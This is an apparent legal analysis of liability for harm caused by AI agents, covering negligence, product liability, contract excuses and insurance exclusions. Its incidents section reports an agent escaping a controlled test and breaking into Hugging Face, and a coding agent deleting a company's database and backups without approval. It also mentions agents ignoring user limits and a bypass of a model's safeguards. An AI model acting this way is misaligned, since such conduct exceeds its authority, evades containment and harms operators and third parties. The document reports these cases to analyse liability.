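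In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the legal researcher Cecil Abungu reports that courts in a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Courts in most states still do, and many of them examine the particular facts closely. Abungu gives the example of a heart patient who dies because a hospital's AI agent wrongly gave them low priority for surgery. In a state such as New York, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed that no reasonable developer would have anticipated that interaction, the family could lose before a jury heard the case.

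The exact accident matters less at the breach stage. Abungu borrows an example from the scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The drivers are equally negligent because they created the same risks, although the second owes far more in damages.

A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) shows why an unpredictable agent can still have a careless developer. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

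B < P × L

If an agent causes harm in one task out of 10,000 and the average loss is $30,000, the expected loss is $3 per task. A human check that costs $1 per task and prevents 80% of the harm would prevent $2.40 of that loss, so a careful company would pay for it. The company needs only rough estimates of how often harm happens and how bad it is to make this decision, even if it can't predict which task will go wrong.

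Proximate cause depends on the details of the particular accident. A claimant can still lose because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unusual, or the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger. Jurors have some discretion in deciding these questions, so two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same AI accident.

### Opacity as a developer's choice

Some legal scholars have argued that if an AI system's developers could not predict what it would do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to have predicted it. On that view, the less developers understand their systems, the harder it is to hold them liable.

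Abungu responds that developers chose to build systems they do not fully understand. Engineers decide which parts of a problem to specify. When they train a system by reinforcement learning, they define a reward and let the system learn how to obtain it. They could use simpler models whose decisions people can follow, such as decision trees, but they usually choose large neural networks for their better performance. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that results from their own design choices.

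Abungu therefore wants courts to judge foreseeability by broad category at the duty stage, so that any personal injury caused by the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of the developer's agent counts as foreseeable. The dead patient's family would then pass the duty stage without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. They would still have to prove breach and proximate cause under the existing rules, which Abungu would keep. States that already presume a duty would need little or no change.

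According to Abungu, two other scholars reach similar conclusions. Gabriel Weil accepts that misuse and complex alignment failures make foreseeability uncertain, but he wants courts to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. His argument concerns proximate cause, so it would help claimants at a stage that Abungu leaves alone. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law needs only limited changes, because a claimant can succeed if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

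Abungu's proposal would get more cases to a jury, where the developer could still win by stressing how strange the accident was. Weil's would also weaken that argument. Herbosch's would do the least to settle the level-of-generality problem, because it would give courts the most room to decide how broad the category should be.

Abungu's argument about choice is weaker than it first appears, because a developer can often choose only between releasing an opaque agent and releasing none. A decision tree could not do most of the work that companies now give to AI agents. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also doubts that anyone can fully predict these systems, because some harms emerge only in real-world use. But a developer who knows that an agent is unpredictable has at least been warned that it may cause harm. That supports a broad view of duty even if nobody could have built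 a more transparent agent.

### Objections to broad categories

Abungu responds to the worry that developers would face liability without any clear limit by pointing out that the proposal covers only personal injury, and only claims against developers over highly autonomous agents. It would therefore exclude the cold store, whose owner lost food and sales. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, where a general-purpose AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This might cover fraud by an agent, but probably not a misjudged cooling schedule.

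Even among personal injuries, almost any harm by an AI agent would seem to count as misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Under Abungu's category, foreseeability would therefore hardly affect whether courts find a duty. It might be simpler for courts to follow Arizona and consider foreseeability only after the duty stage. Kentucky's courts moved away from a fact-heavy duty test because judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial.

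Another objection is that a duty to prevent unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raised this objection to removing foreseeability from duty in general. Abungu replies that foreseeability still matters at the later stages, and that developers can take general precautions, such as using more transparent designs. The reply is convincing for precautions that work against many kinds of failure, such as a spending limit or a human check, which can prevent a loss even if no one imagined the particular mistake behind it.

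Hindsight is a more serious problem. After an accident, a jury may think the agent's behaviour was obvious and wonder why nobody tested for it. American courts try to avoid this by asking what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Using broad categories of harm at the duty stage does not remove the danger, because it sends more cases to juries who already know the outcome. A developer's best protection would be dated records of what it tested, what it found and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

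### Suing over AI as a defective product

Injured people can also sue under product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue product liability claims over the app's design. The ruling came early in the case, so it did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. Abungu cites it as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products.

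American courts would still have to consider foreseeability if they treated AI as a product. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. The parties could argue again over how broadly to describe those risks. Och (2026) points out in *Negligence & AI* that courts are taking up AI cases without a single federal standard for harmful uses, so answers may vary between courts.

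### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which has been in force since January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won by blaming the AI for the harm. It cited Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot as an example. The law was meant to bar this argument before it succeeded anywhere.

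Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as a ban on any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to foreseeability. The bill then had no exception for such evidence. The committee answered that claimants would still have to prove their whole case and defendants could still contest it. Subsection (c) of the final law expressly allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, as well as evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

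A developer sued in California therefore cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the agent caused the harm, but it can still argue that no careful developer would have expected an agent to do what this one did. Logs showing that the agent invented its own plan would be inadmissible as a reason to blame the agent, but could help show that the plan was unforeseeable. Judges will have to explain that distinction to jurors, some of whom may find it hard to follow.

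The exception weakens the law, but the law still makes it harder for a defendant to present the agent as an independent actor whose decision broke the chain of causation. If the cold store were in California, the maintenance firm could blame the developer's design and the developer could blame the firm's supervision, but neither could answer the customer's claim by arguing that the software alone was responsible.

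### The British statement of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on accidental harm by AI under the law of England and Wales. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker, one of the experts consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and lawyers have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

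According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The taskforce thought this autonomy made AI's outputs hard to predict, explain or control, but expected the courts to deal with this by gradually extending existing law.

In negligence law, whether harm by AI counts as foreseeable depends on who the defendant is. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer could have foreseen the relevant one. Companies that turn the model into a specialised product, or use it in their own business, face a greater risk of liability. For example, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans might owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made dangerous errors that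 radiologists would find hard to spot.

Issuing safety updates could make an application developer more likely to owe a duty of care, because the updates may show that the company has taken responsibility for the risk. A&O Shearman doubts that this will discourage updates, since withholding them could itself be careless and would make accidents more likely.

The taskforce was stricter about harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it considered the developer or deployer highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This is easier to reconcile with its lenient view of general-purpose developers if the lenient view is about how people use a model and the stricter one is about how the model behaves. A developer might have no reason to expect anyone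 to use its model to run a cold store, yet have good reason to expect the model to sometimes ignore a user's limits.

The taskforce did not settle how broadly a court should define "acts of the kind". If a failure could happen in any use of a model, the number of possible uses seems a poor reason to excuse its developer.

By contrast, the taskforce thought a developer would rarely be liable if a criminal deliberately misused its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. It compared the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do much more damage than misuse of a knife, which seems right for models that can carry out cyberattacks.

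The taskforce was least confident about highly autonomous agents, particularly several working together, and acknowledged that courts might find it difficult to hold their suppliers liable without developing the law further. The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce warned of "liability gaps" when claimants cannot prove why an autonomous system made a decision. Courts can draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records, or ask whether its conduct materially contributed to the harm. But those methods deal with missing evidence about causation and would not make an unforeseeable act foreseeable.

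### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

European product liability law does not require the victim to prove negligence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that, under the directive's preamble, AI developers should count as manufacturers.

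A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after release. Abungu describes an agent that controls household appliances and turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. In Europe the resident would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but would not have to show that the developer could have predicted the fire. The court would presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. It could also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity made proving it excessively difficult and the resident had shown that it was likely.

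The developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence, often called the development-risk defence, resembles an argument about foreseeability but is harder to use because the developer has the burden of proof and the test is objective. Showing that its own engineers were unaware of the problem is not enough. The relevant period also includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that can send updates to its agent has such control, so it may have to keep up with research long after the release.

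The defence is about discovering a defect, which can be much easier than predicting an accident. Suppose an agent behaves dangerously in one task out of 10,000. If a developer ran 30,000 independent and realistic test tasks, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

That developer would struggle to prove the defect was undiscoverable. The defence would suit a fault that appears only after months of real use, or under conditions no laboratory knew how to reproduce. Even then, the court would have to decide whether the defect was the agent's general tendency to take dangerous shortcuts, which researchers knew about, or the particular flaw that made it turn on a stove.

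*EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that member states can impose liability for undiscoverable defects, so not every European developer will have this defence.

The directive would not help the owner of the cold store. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A business with a purely commercial loss must rely on its contracts or national law.

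The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). A year later, European lawmakers were divided over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

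Britain's equivalent law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability* announces a public consultation on reform, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. One question in the review, according to Freshfields, is whether the development-risk defence should change for products that manufacturers can keep updating.

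### Incidents and test results as warnings

The range of harms that count as foreseeable changes as developers learn more about their systems. Researchers have warned for years about harmful behaviour by AI agents. Abungu cites a 2023 study in which agents based on language models tended to seek power in text-based adventure games. Such a warning supports a broad duty of care, but is little help in deciding which precautions a particular company should have taken.

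A company's test results for its own model are stronger evidence. A developer that reports that its agent ignored a user's limits in 2% of test tasks would struggle to argue later that such behaviour was unforeseeable. The report also provides an estimate of P, the probability of harm in Learned Hand's formula. But it can help the developer too, by showing that the company looked for problems and reduced them before release. Ramakrishnan worries that liability can have perverse effects because society relies on the same companies to discover the risks.

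A much more specific warning came in 2026. According to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction.

After that disclosure, a developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers during a test will find it very hard to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The incident also suggests ordinary precautions, such as checking that a test agent cannot reach outside systems. A court should still judge earlier accidents by what developers knew at the time, though internal records may show that a company knew about a problem before it told the public.

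The break-in is weaker evidence in a case like the cold store, because it did not involve cooling systems or spoiled food. A claimant would have to describe it more broadly, as an agent taking a harmful step that nobody requested. That description fits the cold store well, and a court that accepted Weil's approach might adopt it, but one that examined the particular chain of events would probably consider the break-in too different.

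Knowledge will also vary between defendants. A leading AI developer should know about incidents at its competitors. A maintenance firm that buys an agent cannot reasonably be expected to read every technical report, just as the water company in *Blyth* did not have to know everything a scientist knew, but the firm would be wise to ask its supplier about known failures. The British taskforce thought that professionals who failed to investigate a new AI system properly before using it would probably breach their duty.

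*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the European debate about liability, including for harm during testing. US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, citing cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

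A published test showing that an AI system occasionally fails could be enough to make its developer liable in negligence. The developer's insurer might still have to pay, unless the policy excludes AI. Under the reasoning in the Johnstown landfill case, harm can count as an accident even if the policyholder knew of the risk.

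## Whether an AI failure excuses a party from its contract

In the cold-store example, the customer has a contract with the maintenance firm, which has a contract with the developer. Most commercial losses from AI will probably arise in chains of contracts like this. According to HSF Kramer, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought in a draft of its statement on AI that disputes might rarely need a separate negligence analysis because of this. A business that breaks a promise because an AI system failed will look for an excuse in its contract, and then for someone further up the chain to share the cost.

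A court deciding whether to excuse the business would ask whether it controlled the event, whether the event caused the breach, and whether the parties could have foreseen it. The court would also consider what the business did to limit the damage and which side had accepted the risk. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* explains that the business has to prove its excuse. New York courts accept a force majeure defence only if the clause specifically includes the event, and they read a closing phrase such as "any other cause" as covering only events like those listed. Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad wording between sophisticated companies.

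### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

AI vendors promise so little in their standard terms that they seldom need an excuse for an AI failure. The table compares OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None; "as is" and "as available" |
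| Force majeure | Excuses either side, except from paying, for conditions beyond its reasonable control, such as government action, acts of God and power failures | Excuses either side for circumstances beyond its reasonable control; lists no events |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential loss, including lost profits | The same, with lost revenue, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute also named |
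| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities |

OpenAI's business terms, now dated 1 January 2026, still contain the force majeure wording, according to ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026). They also still exclude consequential loss, according to ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, which counts similar exclusions on 292 of the 352 platforms ConductAtlas tracks. AI vendors have largely copied their terms from the rest of the software industry.

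The Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London compared the main AI vendors' standard terms, and Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) summarises the results. Many vendors can end the contract whenever they like and suspend the service when the law requires it. They often treat a government order as force majeure, which excuses the vendor from performing, while the customer usually has to keep paying.

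Both companies also make the customer responsible for supervision. Anthropic's customers must decide whether a person should review the model's output before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for overseeing those agents as closely as the possible consequences require. A vendor would quote these terms against any customer who argued that the agent had acted alone.

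### When a deployer's own agent makes a mistake

In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses, announced that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* reports that nobody had requested or approved the deletion, which was the most efficient way for the agent to reach its goal. PocketOS's customers lost access to the records they worked from, and the company had to use a three-month-old copy and fill the gaps from emails and calendars.

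If a company in that position claimed force majeure against its own customers, it would probably lose. It chose the agent, gave it access to the database and decided which actions needed approval, so it would struggle to argue that the deletion was beyond its reasonable control. A backup that the agent could not reach would have prevented most of the damage.

The company's best argument would be that nobody could have predicted this particular deletion. That may be true, but it would not be enough under a clause that also requires the cause to be outside the party's control. A business that promises a result also normally takes the risk that its own tools will fail. In its draft, the UK taskforce considered whether behaviour that an AI system had learned by itself could break the chain of causation, as an act of God sometimes does. The taskforce thought courts would be slow to accept this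 because they prefer to hold a person or company responsible.

The deployer has a better case if an outsider hijacked the agent despite reasonable security, especially if its clause lists cyberattacks. A deployer that promised only to take reasonable care, and did so, has not broken the contract and needs no excuse. But according to the taskforce's draft, a developer that guarantees a level of accuracy breaks its contract when the system falls short, however careful it was. In that case, arguing about foreseeability helps neither side.

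### When a supplier's model goes offline

A deployer has a stronger argument about control when its supplier's model stops working, because it cannot repair another company's servers. But its force majeure clause may not cover the outage. A New York judge might well decide that a list of strikes, storms and wars does not include a failed cloud service. If the deployer relies on a general phrase about causes beyond its control, the majority in *TEC Olmos* would ask whether the outage was foreseeable, while the dissenting judge would ask only whether it was beyond the deployer's control. An outage is plainly foreseeable. Anthropic expressly declines in its terms to promise uninterrupted service, so a deployer that signs them has been warned in writing.

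Much then depends on how the deployer responded to the outage, as it did for the American banks whose computers failed. A deployer that had tested a fallback and used it promptly would have the stronger argument. If the deployer had no fallback, the customer could argue that the outage only stopped the AI and that poor planning caused the loss.

The deployer also has to follow the contract's procedure. Quinn Emanuel cites *In re Magna Entertainment Corp.* (2012), in which a court in Delaware agreed that a force majeure event had occurred but refused extra time to a party that had not given notice as the contract required. Giving notice also carries a risk, because the other side may treat it as a refusal to perform if the excuse turns out to be unfounded.

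The model's provider rarely needs these arguments because it made no promise of continuous service. If it had guaranteed uptime in a negotiated contract, it would struggle to describe its own faulty update as an event beyond its control.

### When a provider changes or withdraws a model

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets the company update its services but requires it to tell customers if an update materially reduces the services' functionality. A customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. A provider that retires a model under terms like these has usually not breached its contract, but a deployer that built a service on the model still owes that service to its own customers.

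The customer has the better argument because the deployer agreed to terms that allowed the change, could expect models to be improved or withdrawn, and often had weeks to test a replacement. A higher price for the new model would not excuse the deployer either, just as a 14% increase in costs did not excuse the shipowner whose ship went round the Cape.

A deployer might still be excused if both parties had based the contract on one named model. For example, if they had agreed that a laboratory would repeat a series of tests on that model only, the model's permanent withdrawal would resemble the burning of the Surrey music hall. By contrast, a contract for "AI-assisted cooling" leaves the deployer free to use a different model.

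Changes in a model's behaviour are harder to judge than withdrawals. An update might make the cold store's agent give slightly more weight to saving power, and nobody would notice until the food spoiled. The deployer had enough control to avoid the problem if the provider let customers stay on the old version while they tested the new one. If the provider changed the model without warning, the deployer could fairly say it had no chance to test the change, but it would still have to explain why the agent could turn off the cooling without any other safeguard.

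### When a government orders a shutdown

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its other models running. Terms.Law, a legal website, says the outage lasted nineteen days.

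An order like this gives a provider a stronger excuse than any of the failures above, because the provider cannot lawfully perform. But the directive did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so an American customer could argue that Anthropic itself chose to cut off their access. Quinn Emanuel cites a New York appeal, *Macalloy Corp. v. Metallurg, Inc.* (2001), in which a company could not claim force majeure because it had voluntarily shut its plant when environmental rules became costly. Anthropic could answer that it had no practical way to separate its users by nationality that evening. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) also describes selective compliance as impractical.

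Anthropic would probably not need to win that argument, because its standard terms let it suspend the service if the law prohibits it from serving the customer or would make the service materially more expensive to provide. They also exclude any liability for the suspension.

A customer might also argue that the provider's own conduct led to the order. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, though it considered the technique minor and said other public models could do the same things. It had also warned at launch that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. A bypass was therefore foreseeable, but a recall may not have been. The provider would be in a much weaker position if a court had banned its model for infringing copyright, because the ban would result from its own breach of the law.

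Deployers that had built services on Fable 5 could not rely on the order as an excuse for long, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested rerouting work to another model after checking customer commitments and testing requirements. If a careful deployer could have switched in two days, the order would excuse about two days of delay, even though the model was unavailable for more than two weeks.

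The June order also makes the next one easier to foresee. Mishcon de Reya argues that businesses can no longer treat sudden withdrawal as a remote risk. Quinn Emanuel similarly warns that a general reference to supply problems may not cover a computer chip shortage that was already well known when the parties signed. It advises parties to state whether an event must be unforeseeable and, if so, as of what date.

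### Why vendors exclude the losses that agents cause

Older software mostly gave information to people, who then decided what to do. If the software failed, the most obvious loss was the cost of repairing or replacing it. An AI agent acts directly on the customer's business, so its mistakes cause lost sales, wasted orders and damaged goods. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists profits lost on a mispriced product, revenue lost while a business is disrupted, and data lost when a coding agent deletes a database. Technology contracts commonly exclude liability for all of these losses.

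Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* describes a scenario similar to the cold store, in which an agent reroutes a temperature-sensitive shipment to avoid a delay, and extreme temperatures on the new route ruin the goods. In other scenarios, an agent buys too much stock because it misread duplicated data, or pays for unnecessary air freight. The firm points out that one such decision can cost many times the annual subscription fee that sets the vendor's liability cap.

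Following the two parts of the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, lawyers often treat a loss as direct if it arises in the usual course of things and as consequential if it depends on special circumstances. Lost profits can be either, so a customer could argue that a clause excluding "consequential" damages "including lost profits" excludes only the lost profits that are consequential. The cap on liability still limits any direct lost profits the customer can recover.

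*Hadley* gave parties a reason to disclose unusual risks in advance, but vendors' terms remove most of the benefit of doing so. Anthropic's exclusion and cap apply "even if such damages were foreseeable" and even if the customer gave warning, so a customer who explained exactly what a day's delay would cost could still recover no more than a year's fees.

These clauses have limits. Clifford Chance notes that some legal systems do not let a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. OpenAI's 2025 terms did not cap liability for gross negligence, which is the claim Delta is pursuing against CrowdStrike. A customer with a large loss would therefore have had good reason to investigate how OpenAI tested its model.

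### The cold store in figures

The table gives the results for the original accident, in which the agent switched off the cooling, and for a provider-wide outage. These results apply if the firm did not cap its liability to the customer and the developer's terms resemble those of the large vendors.

| What happened | Firm owes customer | Most the firm gets from developer | Firm bears | Customer bears |
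|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake; court allows the food only | $400,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Agent's mistake; court allows food and lost sales | $2,000,000 | $60,000 | $1,940,000 | $0 |
| Outage; firm excused | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Outage; firm not excused; court allows food and lost sales | $2,000,000 | Probably $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

A court is unlikely to excuse the firm for the agent's mistake, because the firm chose to let the agent control the cooling and a simple temperature limit would have overridden it. The customer can almost certainly recover the $400,000 for the food, because stock spoils in the usual course of things when a cold store's cooling stops. Whether the firm also owes for the lost sales depends on what it knew about the customer's trade when it signed. If it does, a court would deduct any costs the customer saved by not making those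 sales, so $1.6 million is the maximum.

The developer's share is at most $60,000, which is 3% of the whole loss or 15% of the value of the food. The firm may not get even that, because it first has to show that the developer broke a promise, which is difficult if the agent came "as is". It would have a better chance if the documentation had said that the agent kept temperatures within set limits and the developer had given a warranty like OpenAI's. After showing a broken promise, the firm would still have to persuade a court or arbitrator that its liability for the food was a direct loss.

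The cap can be smaller than it looks because it depends on fees already paid. If the firm pays monthly and the accident happens after three months, the limit is $15,000. The cap also normally limits the vendor's total liability, so losses from ten spoiled cold stores would all count against it.

The developer could face a larger bill if it had built the agent on OpenAI's model under the 2025 terms and the cold store sued OpenAI for negligence. The developer would then have to cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs from any outside claim related to its application. The cap did not apply to that duty, so the small developer could have unlimited liability to OpenAI, a much larger company whose own liability was mostly capped.

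Now suppose that the agent made no mistake. The provider's model went offline for all of its customers, and the cooling units stopped because no commands arrived. The firm could not have prevented the outage, so it has a real argument for an excuse if its clause covers failures by outside suppliers. A closed cold store warms slowly, so the result would probably depend on whether the firm could have gotten an engineer there within a few hours to switch the units to manual control.

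A provider-wide outage would stop the cooling at all the firm's sites at once, and the firm might not get engineers to every store before the food spoiled. The firm would call that beyond its control. The customer would reply that anyone who runs every site through one provider should expect them all to fail together. The customer's argument seems stronger, unless the firm could not have installed a cheap local thermostat.

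The developer would probably owe nothing for the outage, because it never promised uninterrupted service. With the facts changed this way, the firm might pay nothing, but it would also lose its small claim against the developer.

### Clauses that lawyers propose

Many clauses that lawyers now recommend would prevent losses as well as decide who pays for them. Foley & Lardner wants contracts to set limits on amounts, quantities and route changes beyond which an agent must ask a person, and to specify who pays if the manual override is unavailable. Lander & Rogers suggests listing actions the agent must not take without approval, such as deleting data or altering logs. The customer would test whether the agent refused to take them before accepting it. Vendors would also have to give notice of updates, get the customer's consent for those above an agreed threshold, and reverse any change the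 customer had not approved.

For the cold store, such a contract might require a person's approval before the agent keeps the cooling off for more than 20 minutes or lets the temperature pass a set point. This term would probably be worth more to the firm than a higher cap. It would also make the developer's breach much easier to prove, because the firm would only have to show that the agent exceeded a limit without approval.

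Several of the law firms want vendors to keep detailed logs and give customers access to them. A party that claims force majeure has to prove what caused the failure, which is hard for a deployer that cannot reconstruct what its agent did. The customer needs the same records to show that the failure came from the agent rather than from bad data or the customer's own settings.

Higher caps would help, but probably less than they appear to. A cap of five times the yearly fees, or $300,000, would not cover even the spoiled food, which would take nearly seven times the fees. Few vendors would accept a cap that high for a $60,000 sale. Clifford Chance expects customers to get better terms on large or bespoke contracts than on standard products. Lander & Rogers thinks vendors may resist general liability for an agent's decisions but accept it for particular duties, such as monitoring the agent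 or keeping backups. That seems a sensible compromise, because the vendor controls whether it does those things.

The parties can also name AI events in the force majeure clause. A deployer will want to list outages, withdrawn models and government orders. Its customer might accept these if the clause requires a fallback and excludes mistakes by the deployer's own agent. Bristows would take regulatory changes out of the clause and instead give the customer notice, lower fees or a right to leave. Terms.Law would let the vendor treat government action as force majeure, but let the customer end the contract if the outage lasted longer than an agreed number of days.

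### A promise to carry insurance

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) observes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. Suppose the maintenance firm promised the cold store that it would carry $2 million of liability insurance covering its services, and its insurer then excluded AI at the next renewal. The firm may already be in breach, even though the cooling still works.

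The firm's obligation depends on exactly what it promised. If it promised only to hold a general liability policy with a $2 million limit, it still holds one, even though the policy no longer covers the firm's main risk. If it promised insurance for all liability arising from its services, the firm has to fill the gap left by the exclusion.

Under *Kel Kim*, that gap would be hard to excuse in New York. The roller-rink tenant lost partly because the parties could have anticipated trouble finding insurance, although they had signed the lease several years before insurers withdrew. A firm that signs today would find it much harder to claim surprise. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A general force majeure clause would probably not help, since the tenant's did not.

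The firm's excuse is also weaker because it has ways to comply that the tenant lacked. It could stop using the agent and run the cooling with ordinary controls, or look for separate AI insurance. Either might be expensive, but courts rarely excuse a party because the cost of performance has risen.

In Delaware, the firm might do better with a clause that excused any failure beyond its control, because courts there are more willing to apply broad language as written. The firm would still have to explain why it could not have removed the agent.

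If the firm has no excuse, the customer may be able to end the contract even though no food has spoiled, as Kel Kim's landlord sought to do. If an accident happens before the customer ends the contract, the customer could argue that the firm should pay whatever the promised insurance would have paid. The firm could avoid much of this with a contract that requires insurance only if it is available at a reasonable price, requires the firm to tell the customer about any new exclusion, and lets the firm switch off the agent until it finds other cover.

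## How insurers began to exclude AI, 2023 to 2026

Until recently, a business whose AI system injured someone or damaged property could usually claim on its existing policies, because they did not mention AI. This is silent cover, like the silent cyber cover in older policies, and the insurer has not charged for it. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, gives examples. General liability insurance might pay for an accident involving an autonomous vehicle, employment practices insurance for discrimination by an AI hiring tool, and property or cyber insurance for income lost when a logistics platform fails.

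Insurers worry about silent cover partly because an AI system can repeat the same fault many times. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

At least one insurer, Hamilton Insurance Group, seems to have written an AI exclusion in 2023 or early 2024. Its wording, quoted in Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI and names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. The mention of Bard suggests the date, because Google launched Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

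### The three ISO forms

ISO published its AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. Three of them apply to general liability and product risks. They are optional, and each removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
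| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Separate policy section for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three share the Insurance Services Office (ISO) definition of generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that ISO's parent company, Verisk, drew on definitions from government sources and the NAIC.

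An insurer worried mainly about defamation by chatbots can use CG 40 48 and still cover physical accidents. The broader CG 40 47 excludes both. All of these forms apply whether or not the harm was foreseeable, and however carefully the business tested its system.

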